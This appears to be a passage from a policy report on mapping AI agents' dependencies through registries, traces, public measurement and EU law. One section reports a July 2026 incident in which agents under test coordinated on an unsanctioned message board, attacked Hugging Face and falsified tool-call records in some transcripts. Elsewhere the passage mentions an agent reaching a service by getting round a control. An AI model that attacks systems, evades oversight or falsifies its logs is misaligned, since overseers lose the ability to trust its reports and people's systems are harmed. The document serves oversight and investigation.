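Pairwise codes protect privacy but remove information needed for the dependency map. Suppose the ten agents in the earlier example all use the same courier, payment service and warehouse, and each of the three companies gives an authority a list of the codes it has seen. The authority receives 30 different codes. It can tell that each company serves ten agents, so it would still notice a heavily used service. But it cannot tell whether ten agents depend on all three companies or 30 agents depend on one each.

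The registry could solve this by replacing the 30 codes with ten labels, Agent 1 to Agent 10, before the lists reached the authority. The authority could then draw the map without learning the deployers' names. But the registry could reconstruct any agent's dealings from the same lists, which would make it very powerful.

The registry could also help measure concentration. Hadfield and colleagues want each agent to have a registered profile with a bill of materials naming its models. The registry could calculate the index of 0.58 from ten accurate profiles and publish it without names. The figure would be accurate only if owners updated their profiles whenever they changed models.

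### What identifiers give a regulator

A complete register of the ten agents would let an authority place each one on its map, but not the links between them. The authority can map those links only if agents exchange codes when they interact and somebody records the exchange. When the retailer's assistant books a delivery, its request must include its code, the courier's reply must include the courier's own code, and at least one side must store both.

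Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe how this could help police investigate scam calls. In their example, a scammer's agent creates several helpers, perhaps through different AI companies, and each makes calls through a telephone service. The service stores the helper's code with the record of each call. After victims complain, police can follow the codes back to the original agent and the scammer. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police might find the scammer through internet addresses anyway, so the codes might only save time. The scammer could also use a company that does not issue codes.

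Some statistics require an identifier for only one side of an interaction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests counting identifiers to measure how widely agents are used in high-risk settings. For example, a bank could report what share of its large transfers came from agents without disclosing which other services those agents used.

Voluntary codes leave large gaps in a map because a link needs a known agent at each end. If half of all agents carry codes and calls between them are random, only a quarter of calls connect two identified agents:

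0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

At 95% coverage the share rises to about 90%, but the missing agents probably still include many whose owners don't want them found.

Services could close some of the gaps by requiring codes, much as "no LEI, no trade" made companies get an LEI. For now, Chan and colleagues favour a mild version, where services might limit how quickly unidentified agents can act but would not shut them out. They see a stronger case for requiring codes when agents make large payments or contact people. Services would still need a way to recognise an agent that logs in with its owner's password. People who run their own agents would also need an easy way to get codes, or the rule would push them towards large AI companies. Whether an authority can order services to demand codes is a separate legal question.

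A code also does not show who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. If the refund assistant pays the wrong customer €5,000, its name may show that the retailer controls the domain, but whether S has to cover the loss depends on the contract and the law.

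It would make sense for a first register to require one code per deployment and concentrate on agents that can move money or change other people's records. Each entry could name the deployer, the supplier and a contact who can stop the agent. The deployer would keep the codes of individual copies. An authority could test the register by picking 100 recent payments made by agents and trying to reach, within an hour, someone who could stop each agent.

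## Agent activity logs: what an agent was declared to use and what it used

Many deployers already log what their agents do, mainly to find faults. An authority could use these logs to check registers and bills of materials.

### Lists that go out of date during a run

An advance list of connections suits most ordinary software, because programmers write those connections into the code. But an agent can add new ones while it works.

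An agent can start using a new service when a tool server changes its list of tools. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, this list comes with an expiry time, and an agent's software is notified of changes only if it requests notifications, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement. Suppose the retailer's assistant hasn't requested them and fetches a courier's list at 10:00 that is valid for an hour. At 10:05 the courier adds a tool that insures parcels through an outside insurer. The assistant could start using the insurer at 11:00, although nobody at the retailer has changed anything.

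An agent can also load a skill, which is a document of instructions that it reads and acts on. If the assistant searched a marketplace and loaded a skill for customs forms, it might start calling a tariff database that the retailer doesn't know about. When the assistant hands a task to the courier's agent, that agent uses its own model and tools.

### Permitted, declared and used

It helps to keep three sets apart: the services an agent may use under its access rights, the services its deployer has declared, and the services it used during some period. Here is how they might differ for the retailer's assistant:

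| Service | May use | Declared | Used in September | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Yes | Yes | Yes | The declaration is right |
| Payment service | Yes | Yes | Yes | The declaration is right |
| Standby courier | Yes | Yes | No | It is a fallback, or an old entry |
| Address checker | Yes | No | Yes | The declaration is out of date |
| Staff email | Yes | No | No | The assistant has access it may not need |
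| Backup payment service | No | Yes | No | The fallback would fail |
| File-sharing site | No | No | Yes | The assistant got round a control, or the list of access rights is wrong |

The retailer can discover the address checker and the file-sharing site only from a log. It doesn't need one for the email and backup payment rows, which it can find by comparing its declarations with its access settings. A service's absence from the log is weak evidence that it is unnecessary, since the assistant might need the standby courier only once a year.

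An authority could summarise the table by the share of used services that the retailer had declared, which is two out of four, or 50%. But suppose the assistant made 10,000 calls in September: 6,000 to the order database, 3,500 to the payment service, 499 to the address checker and one to the file-sharing site. Measured by calls, the declaration covers 95% of use. That figure is correct, but it gives almost no weight to the call to the file-sharing site, which is the one most worth investigating.

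### Studies of declarations and behaviour

For *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues analysed skills' files and ran the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Of 6,061 marketplace listings with readable settings, only 770, or about 13%, declared any tools. These declarations list tools the agent may use without asking for confirmation. They do not block other tools, and their format cannot express access to passwords or other credentials, so they provide little information about what a skill can reach.

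*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. In its illustrative example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. A model choosing tools would see only the description.

The most common fault behind the 9.93% figure was a description that promised more than the code could do. This would add a false link to a dependency map but not hide a real one, so the figure is not the share of tools with hidden dependencies. Shi and colleagues used a language model to judge the tools, asking it once to confirm that description and code agreed and once to look for disagreement, with a further step to settle conflicting answers. This reduces bias from the wording of the question, though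 the model can still misread code. A tool's code may also contain a connection that no agent ever triggers, so checking the code does not show which connections agents used.

Marketplaces may not catch such errors. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the skill registry ClawHub scans for known malicious code and exposed credentials but cannot verify that a skill's documentation matches what the skill does. No public study appears to compare deployers' declarations with logs from agents in everyday use, which is the comparison an authority would most need.

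### One refund as a trace

A trace links the log records of one agent run. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call. All the spans in a trace share a trace ID, and each one also includes the ID of the span that led to it, so a computer can reconstruct the sequence of operations as a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for such data, has drafted conventions for agents. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August.

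With invented details, a refund that involves collecting a parcel might produce this trace:

| Span | Operation | Led to by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent` | | The refund assistant starts a run |
| 2 | `chat` | 1 | The assistant calls M-latest; M-2026-08 answers with a request to look up the order |
| 3 | `execute_tool` | 1 | The assistant's software looks up the order |
| 4 | `chat` | 1 | M-2026-08 answers with a request to arrange a collection |
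| 5 | `invoke_agent` | 1 | The assistant hands the collection to the courier's agent |
| 6 | `chat` | 5 | The courier's agent calls model N |
| 7 | `execute_tool` | 5 | The courier's agent books a slot at the warehouse |

Span 2 records the model's request for the lookup, and span 3 records the tool call itself. If the call failed, span 3 would be missing or contain an error, but span 2 would still record the request.

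The record of a model call has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. If the software fills in both, the log shows which model answered a request for a name such as M-latest. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* only recommends recording the model that answered. It requires the provider's name and warns that this may not be the real provider. Several platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software built for that format might record "openai" when another company's model answered. The model name and server address can help correct the mistake.

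For the hand-over, Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, recommends that the calling agent record span 5 and the called agent record its own work under its own name. Honeycomb displays an agent without a name as "Unknown", and a map would merge all unnamed agents into one point.

### From traces to a map

To turn traces into a map, a computer can follow four steps:

1. For each model call, tool call and hand-over, find the agent that made it.
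2. Replace the names in the log with common codes.
3. Combine all calls between the same two points into one link.
4. Give the link a weight.

The trace above yields five links. The assistant connects to M-2026-08, the order database and the courier's agent, and the courier's agent connects to N and the warehouse.

The choice of weight can change which links look important. Suppose 1,000 runs of the assistant produce these totals:

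| Assistant's link to | Calls | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| M-2026-08 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| Order database | 1,150 | 980 |
| Courier's agent | 300 | 300 |
| Address checker | 900 | 20 |

The share of runs that use a dependency is a better weight here than the number of calls. The assistant used the address checker in 2% of runs and the courier's agent in 30%. The address checker still received three times as many calls, because it kept returning errors and the assistant retried about 45 times in each of those runs.

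Neither weight shows what would happen if a service stopped, but spans can record errors, so the retailer could look at past failures. If the order database was unavailable in 50 runs and 48 of those refunds failed, the assistant needs it. If the address checker returned errors in 20 runs and 19 of those refunds still went through, the assistant can manage without it. This is stronger evidence than a deployer's opinion of which services are critical, but it requires a record of whether each refund succeeded, and there is none for a service that has never failed.

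### Where the trace breaks

Spans 6 and 7 join the retailer's trace only if the assistant sends the trace code to the courier and the courier's software copies it into its own records. If the courier's software ignores the code, it starts a new trace. The map then has one link from the retailer to the courier's agent and another from some courier job to model N, with nothing to connect them. The retailer could not see that an outage of N might disrupt the 30% of its refunds that involve the courier.

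Even small differences in format can cause this. The documentation of Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agent software, gives the example of one side storing the code under the name "traceparent" while the other looks for it under "otel.traceparent". A finalized Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal fixes the names for MCP. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's description of the July version, fixed names allow a trace to follow a tool call through the server and into whatever that server calls.

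That still depends on someone connecting the parts. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, which documents a kit for building servers in Ruby, says the kit passes the code along unchanged but leaves the programmer to link it to a tracing system. The framework in Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* adds the code to outgoing tool calls, but its receiving side covers only servers that run in the same process, so a courier's remote server would need its own arrangements.

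Even if the courier does everything right, its spans may stay in its own database. The retailer and courier would have to exchange spans, or both give them to an authority, before anyone could see the whole tree.

Investigators without a shared code can try to match records by time. Suppose the courier's agent receives 30 evenly spaced requests a minute, and the two firms' clocks may differ by up to two seconds either way. The investigators must then consider a four-second window, which contains two requests on average. For a single refund, they could compare order details to guess the right request. Over thousands of refunds, wrong guesses would link firms that never dealt with each other.

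### Sampling and rare links

Firms often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A random sample works well for common links and badly for rare ones. Suppose the assistant uses a particular peer, a customs agent, in 5 of 1,000 runs, and the retailer keeps each run with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one of the five survives is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The retailer would therefore miss the customs agent about 19 times out of 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the retailer would have to keep about 45% of all runs or, at 1,000 runs a day, continue sampling at 1% for about 60 days.

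The sample can also mislead the retailer when it does catch a rare connection. It contains about ten runs, so if one of them used the customs agent, the retailer would estimate that 10% of its runs do, when the true figure is 0.5%.

Better rules would treat rare links differently:

- Count every call by service before deleting any traces.
- Keep the whole trace of any run that uses a service found in fewer than 1% of runs.
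- Keep every run that ends in an error or moves a large sum.
- Keep a random 1% of the rest.

If none of the 1,000 runs triggered the third rule, the retailer would keep all five customs runs and about ten others. That is about 50% more runs than random sampling alone would keep, but if the logs are complete, the sample is certain to include the customs agent. Analysts would need to count each randomly chosen run as 100 runs and each customs run as one. Otherwise they would conclude that a third of all runs use the customs agent.

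OpenTelemetry lists details, such as the requested model and the server's address, that software should record at the start of an operation because they can help decide what to keep. So software can recognise an unfamiliar server as soon as a call begins. But the run may be half over by then, so the software has to hold each trace until the run ends or it will lose the steps that led to the call.

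Sampling is even harder when two firms do it separately. If the retailer and the courier each keep a random 1% of traces, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both keep their records of a given hand-over. They would avoid this by choosing traces by the last digits of the shared code, as with two-sided reports. The courier could also keep any trace that the retailer flagged as rare.

### Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

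The largest public test of agent logs so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

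The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files, but the board also held about 63,000 separate messages. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17. The other was a set of around 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent run.

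The investigators compared the two sources to check for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were incomplete, however, so the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

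This check could not find agents that had communicated only through other channels, because OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. The investigators saw signs that agents had exchanged some files through outside services, but believed this was a small part of the communication.

The order of events was also uncertain. The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They tested their method against exact times for 20 actions.

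The agents may also have altered the evidence. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the record differed from what the agent had run. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out more careful ones. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that could have let them edit it, though METR thought significant changes were unlikely.

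METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to read the records, or around $300 per transcript. It relied heavily on AI agents for the reading, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, so METR could not rule out that its reading agents had misled it.

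METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including what in the agents' training had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This was in some ways an easy case, because a single company ran all the agents and could hand over records from both ends of a message. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 50 deployers, investigators would first have had to find out whom to ask. A register of declared services would not have helped them find the message board, which was neither permitted nor declared.

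### Logs as data for supervisors

An authority that collected traces from many firms today would receive them in different formats. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the agent conventions in every OpenTelemetry release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, changed the field for the provider's name from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name would miss every older record. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing software to keep the old format as the default for now, so that upgrades do not break their customers' systems. As a result, two firms can follow the advice and still produce records that a computer cannot compare directly. The authority could choose one version and require firms to convert their records to it.

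The logging conventions serve people who want to know why an agent is slow, expensive or wrong. Their fields record how much text a model processes and identify software and servers, but not the legal entity that runs a server. A supervisor would have to add a legal entity identifier (LEI) or look up the owner. For a dependency map, a firm could report just the caller, the service, the model version, the date and the number of calls.

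Leaving out the content of messages would also save storage. If an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and each run has 20 spans of one kilobyte, the logs take up 73 gigabytes a year. Keeping the full text of ten model calls per run would add about a terabyte a year, if each call contains everything said so far and is five kilobytes longer than the last (5 + 10 + … + 50 = 275 kilobytes per run). The CAT's costs per event suggest that either amount is cheap to store, but METR's bill shows that analysis can cost far more. The full text can explain why an agent acted as it did, but it may also contain customers' personal data.

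How long firms should keep their logs depends on how long faults take to discover. A developer who expects to fix most problems within a month has little reason to keep traces for a year. Suppose the retailer deletes its traces after 90 days and learns in January that the model misread dates in September. It could no longer check individual refunds from September, but if it had kept daily counts for each link, it would still know which days it used the faulty version.

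A firm can make later changes to a log detectable by including in each record a hash of the previous one and sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour. If someone then altered an old record, the hashes would no longer match. This check does not detect records that were false when they entered the log, such as the falsified tool calls in the OpenAI transcripts. To catch those, an investigator needs a record that the agent did not write.

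The service that receives the agent's calls may keep its own record of them. The deployer can also create a separate record by routing all the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. The July version of MCP makes this easier because every request sent over the web must now name the tool in its header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. The server must reject a request if its header and contents do not match. If the gateway recorded 10,000 calls in a month and the agent's own log contained 9,990, the deployer could identify the ten missing calls and investigate them. The gateway would still miss any call that bypassed it, so the deployer would also have to block other routes to the internet and test the block periodically.

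## Measuring AI dependencies from outside, without mandatory reports

Firms keep most agent logs private, but some evidence of dependencies is public. Suppliers publish documentation, programmers share code, and tool servers answer requests from outsiders. Researchers have used this evidence to map some dependencies without requiring firms to report them.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

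For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The index, apparently still the latest edition, describes the agents as of 31 December 2025.

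Nearly all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Apart from the companies that make those models, only Chinese developers ran their own. Nine agents for businesses let the customer choose among several providers, and their documentation shows which models were available but not which one a customer chose.

The developers disclosed much less about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are formal safety and evaluation documents. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does.

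Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and only four made substantive comments. The Index therefore marks missing information as "none found", which is different from a confirmed "none". It leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use, so a bank's own claims agent would not appear however much money it handled.

### Counting public tools

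Scans of code repositories are much broader but less detailed. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a marketplace for tool servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After a language model removed documentation, unrelated code and other unsuitable entries, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, used the data in a trial with British financial authorities. The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These totals are approximate because a language model also did this classification, and human checkers agreed with it 83% of the time. A financial regulator could still use an increase this large to decide where to look next.

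Public lists overstate how many working components exist. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found that only about half were valid projects. The rest included placeholders and abandoned copies. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) searched for applications that use these components, and a manual check of 68 candidates confirmed only 21. Individual lists also miss projects. Only 6.9% of the projects Guo and colleagues found appeared in four or more marketplaces, so a scan of one marketplace would overlook many of them.

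Downloads give a rough idea of which tools people use, but Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures. Downloads also don't measure how often a tool is called. A firm that installs a tool on 200 new virtual machines a day can add 6,000 downloads a month. Another firm might download the tool once, copy it internally and call it a million times, but add only one download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

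The result depends heavily on the measure used. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google accounted for about 5% of the tools in Stein's data but 58% of the downloads. Neither figure shows which agent called which tool, so this kind of scan finds many tools to put on a dependency map but few of the links between agents and tools.

General-purpose tools, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months of the study, make the links even harder to find. An outsider can guess the dependency if a deployer downloads a tool for issuing refunds through one payment company. But an agent with a tool that operates a web browser could use almost any service on the internet.

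### Where tool servers run

Some tool servers run on the user's own computer, where outsiders cannot reach them, but others accept connections over the internet. By May 2026 the scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible addresses for such servers, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). To confirm that an address belongs to a live tool server, a researcher can send the opening message of the Model Context Protocol and check for a valid reply, as in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026).

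Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses, 150 from Smithery and 29 from the official MCP registry. Sohail looked up the network behind each of the 76 that responded and found 65 on Cloudflare's, which gave a concentration index of 0.74.

That figure depends heavily on the sample. All 56 Smithery servers that responded shared one web domain belonging to Smithery. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, as the totals imply, the other 20 servers look much less concentrated:

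| Network | All 76 servers | 20 servers from the official registry |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 | 9 |
| Google Cloud | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon Web Services | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 1 | 1 |
| Two other networks | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Concentration index | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The lower figure is still just above Sohail's 0.25 threshold for high concentration. But it is based on 20 servers, and the 0.74 mostly reflects one marketplace's choice of network. Cloudflare also relays traffic for websites that run elsewhere, so a server on its network may run in another company's data centre. A Cloudflare outage could still cut agents off from that server.

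Similar methods have worked well for the web. Sohail cites Moura and others, who measured domain name system queries and found that a few cloud providers handled a disproportionate share. Other researchers found that independent websites had moved onto shared hosting companies. None of these researchers needed mandatory reports, because a browser has to find a website's address before opening the site, and anyone else can look up the same address.

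An agent's call to its model leaves no such public record. The call usually goes straight from the deployer's or supplier's server to the provider's. Domain records can offer a hint, since some online services ask business customers to prove they own a domain by adding a line of text to its records. That line shows that someone at the company once set up an account, but not that the company's agent uses that account.

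Scanners also cannot inspect most of the tool servers they find. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a login to list their tools. These logins protect the servers from strangers, so a regulator is unlikely to want owners to remove them to make scanning easier.

### Supplier lists and what leaves the browser

The security company UpGuard explains that EU data protection law requires companies to tell business customers which subcontractors process personal data for them, and that many publish the list. An outsider can search these lists for model providers. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, examined 2,400 business software providers for a 2026 report. According to Enterprise DNA, 63.6% of those that advertised AI features named no outside AI subcontractor in their legal documents.

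The 63.6% were not necessarily hiding a provider. Some may run their own models, and others may not send personal data to the model, in which case the rule does not apply. DataGrail also has a commercial interest in finding a problem. A list can also overstate a company's dependencies by naming a provider that it no longer uses or uses only for an optional feature.

A partial list of AI dependencies may mislead customers more than no list at all. VentureBeat describes a hypothetical recruiting tool whose contract names Claude. The customer reviews Anthropic's security and approves the purchase, but the tool also sends job applications to OpenAI's and Google's models.

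Researchers can check some lists of data recipients against network traffic. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded which outside companies received data while people used 20 AI chatbots, and compared them with the chatbots' privacy policies. Eight policies did not name the companies that received data. Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that was receiving readable text from conversations.

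This is good evidence of an undeclared runtime dependency, but it covers only traffic that leaves the user's device. If a chatbot company's server forwards the conversation to a model provider, the user's browser shows only a connection to the chatbot company. The method is therefore better at finding analytics and advertising services than models.

Website owners can count visits by agents to their sites. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that would let a website verify a visit. Six agents identified themselves the same way an ordinary Chrome browser does, so a website's visitor statistics would probably count some of them as people.

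### Usage data from a routing service

OpenRouter gives developers access to many models through one connection, and in 2025 it offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The developer chooses a model, and OpenRouter forwards the request and records the model, the provider and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). *State of AI* (2026) analysed billions of these records, which did not include customers' names.

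OpenRouter also publishes weekly lists of the applications that use each model most. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used these lists to link named applications to named models, which very few other public sources allow. In the week before 11 April 2025, the chat application Chub AI processed about 17.4 billion tokens. Applications can opt out of the lists, and a firm that buys directly from a model provider never appears in them.

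The data can also show how far a customer relies on one model. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), the most-used model handled about 79% of an OpenRouter account's tokens on average. This figure could make switching look easier than it is, because the shares cover each account's whole lifetime. An account that used only one model for eight months and then only another for two, at a steady rate, would have a top share of 80% without ever using both at once.

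OpenRouter's customers are probably unusual as well. A service that makes switching easy will attract developers who want to switch, while a bank with one large contract has little need for it. The platform's size alone does not remove this bias, although *State of AI* says it gives a representative view of large-scale use.

### Guessing the model from its answers

Language models differ in how often they give particular answers, which can help identify them. Suppose researchers repeatedly ask two models, M and N, to name a colour, and the answer is "blue" 62% of the time for M and 48% for N. They then ask an agent the same question 100 times and get "blue" 61 times. Such a count usually varies by about five by chance, so the agent is more likely to run on M than on N. Real tests use many questions and compare the patterns of answers.

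Checking a supplier's claim about which model it provides is easier than identifying an unknown model, because the tester needs only one model for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers this way to see whether they supplied the models they advertised. An authority could do the same with the model named in an AI bill of materials if it had access to a trustworthy copy of that model.

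The tests have known weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprinting failed to detect compressed copies of a model. A provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix answers from two models, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. Even an honest provider can fail, because settings and serving software can change a model's answers enough to mislead a simple comparison, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns. Agents can be harder to test because they may be instructed to refuse unrelated questions, as when a refund assistant is asked about colours.

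Even a fairly accurate test can mislabel many agents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents run on M, and the test recognises M 95% of the time but mistakes another model for M 5% of the time:

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 agents correctly labelled M
- 0.05 × 900 = 45 agents wrongly labelled M

The test finds 140 agents on M, and nearly a third of those labels are wrong. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the overall share:

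(0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10

The correction recovers the true 10% but doesn't identify which 45 labels are wrong. Such a test could therefore help estimate concentration, but an authority that used it to warn M's users of a fault would contact 45 deployers unnecessarily and miss five.

### What an outage reveals

When a model stops working, agents that depend on it may stop too, and anyone using them can notice. An outage shows directly what a failure does, which contracts and supplier lists cannot show. But published research on such incidents has often relied on companies' internal data. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), for example, used Microsoft's records and found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in the company's language model services.

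An earlier Microsoft study, *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs* (2024), examined 353 cloud incidents, about half of which came from failures in other services. The researchers took the list of those services from the company's own dependency tracker. An outside observer without such a list would have to infer the links by observing which services failed together.

Suppose an observer sends a simple request to 1,000 agents every few minutes, and each agent has a 2% chance of failing during any given hour for reasons unrelated to M. If M is down for an hour, about 20 agents will fail by coincidence. The observer can reduce such false links by waiting for more outages:

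| Separate outages of M | Agents expected to fail in all of them by coincidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.008 |

This works only if the other failures are unrelated to M's. If M and an agent's own software run in the same data centre, both may fail every time the building loses power, even if the agent never calls M. The observer would need outages with different causes to tell whether the agent depends on M or only shares its data centre.

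Fallbacks create the opposite error. An agent that switches to N when M fails will appear independent of M, although a fault in M's answers would still affect it. Outages are also rare, and nobody can responsibly cause one to collect data.

### Could public evidence replace a mandate?

The case against a broad mandate is that researchers have already found some of what regulators want to know, at little cost to firms. Staufer and colleagues identified the three dominant model families without power to demand information, and Stein found growth in payment tools. If documentation shows that suppliers X and Y both use M, an authority need not ask each of their seven customers to report it. Regulators can also track a fast-changing market more closely through public sources than through an annual form.

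But the links that matter most may be the hardest to see. The connection between a bank's internal agent and its payment system is private, unlike a hobbyist's tool on GitHub. Stein treats the results as a lower bound and says that monitoring public tools must be combined with data on private ones. The method would stop being useful if agents began building their own tools as needed. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

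Public evidence may also shrink once regulators start acting on it. A supplier that now voluntarily names its model provider could switch to "a leading AI company" if naming it led to inspections.

On balance, outside measurement is a good reason to narrow a mandate. An authority could compile the public information itself and ask suppliers only to correct it and fill the gaps. Stein similarly sees tool monitoring as most useful for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data. Deployers would still have to report which agents they use for important work, because almost none of the methods above reveals that.

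### Checking compulsory reports from outside

Outside evidence can also show whether firms have left links out of a compulsory register. Suppose an authority collects 200 possible links from supplier lists, network traffic and model tests, and finds 150 of them in the register. It should ask the firms about the other 50 before calling the register 75% complete. If 20 turn out to be unused suppliers or wrong guesses, the register contains 150 of 180 real links, or 83%.

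Even the corrected figure may be too high, because firms are more likely to report links that outsiders can see. Suppose there are 10,000 real links, of which 2,000 are visible from outside. Firms report 90% of the visible links and half of the hidden ones:

(0.9 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 8,000) ÷ 10,000 = 58%

A check based on visible links would suggest that the register was 90% complete. The two-list estimate used earlier for reports of calls would fail for the same reason. A poor result is therefore strong evidence that a register is incomplete, but a good result provides little evidence about how well it covers private links.

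An outage is a better check because it can expose private dependencies as well as public ones. After M fails, the authority could ask a random sample of deployers, including some that reported no link to M, whether any of their agents stopped. If 40 agents in the sample stopped because of M but the register linked only 25 of them to M, the authority could ask the deployers of the other 15 why the link was missing.

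## The legal power to demand dependency data

Outside evidence leaves most private links hidden, so an authority that wanted to see them would need a legal power to obtain the data. Four powers matter, and a law can grant one without the others:

| Power | What an authority could do with it |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Make the retailer keep a log of its assistant's refunds for two years |
| Demand in one case | Make the retailer hand over the log of one refund |
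| Regular reports | Make the retailer list the assistant's models and tools every quarter |
| Sharing | Pass that list to another authority, at home or abroad |

A demand for a log is useless if the retailer was free to delete it. Demands made case by case will also rarely reveal a shared model before it fails.

### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It has no separate category for agents, so an agent counts as an AI system (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). In the example of the Irish retailer, the developer of M is a model provider, supplier S is a system provider and the retailer is a deployer. The payment service in Singapore is none of these if it runs ordinary software. The Act also covers M's American developer, because it applies to providers outside the EU that place a model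 or system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Most of the record-keeping duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists as high-risk credit scoring, safety components of critical infrastructure and software for sorting job applications. According to Nannini and colleagues, an ordinary customer-service agent is not high-risk unless it becomes part of decisions about credit or insurance. The main duty that applies to such an agent under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. As of April 2026, the Commission called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

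### Documentation, logs and the public database

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system. Under an annex, the documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems, and how the provider used pre-trained components from third parties. It should therefore contain some declared dependencies, although the Act does not prescribe a machine-searchable format. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and hand it over if an authority makes a reasoned request.

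Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they need not include every tool call.

Under Article 49, providers must also register most high-risk systems in an EU database, much of which is public. An entry names the provider and describes the system's purpose but has no field for the underlying model or the tools. If M failed, a search of the database would not find the systems that run on it.

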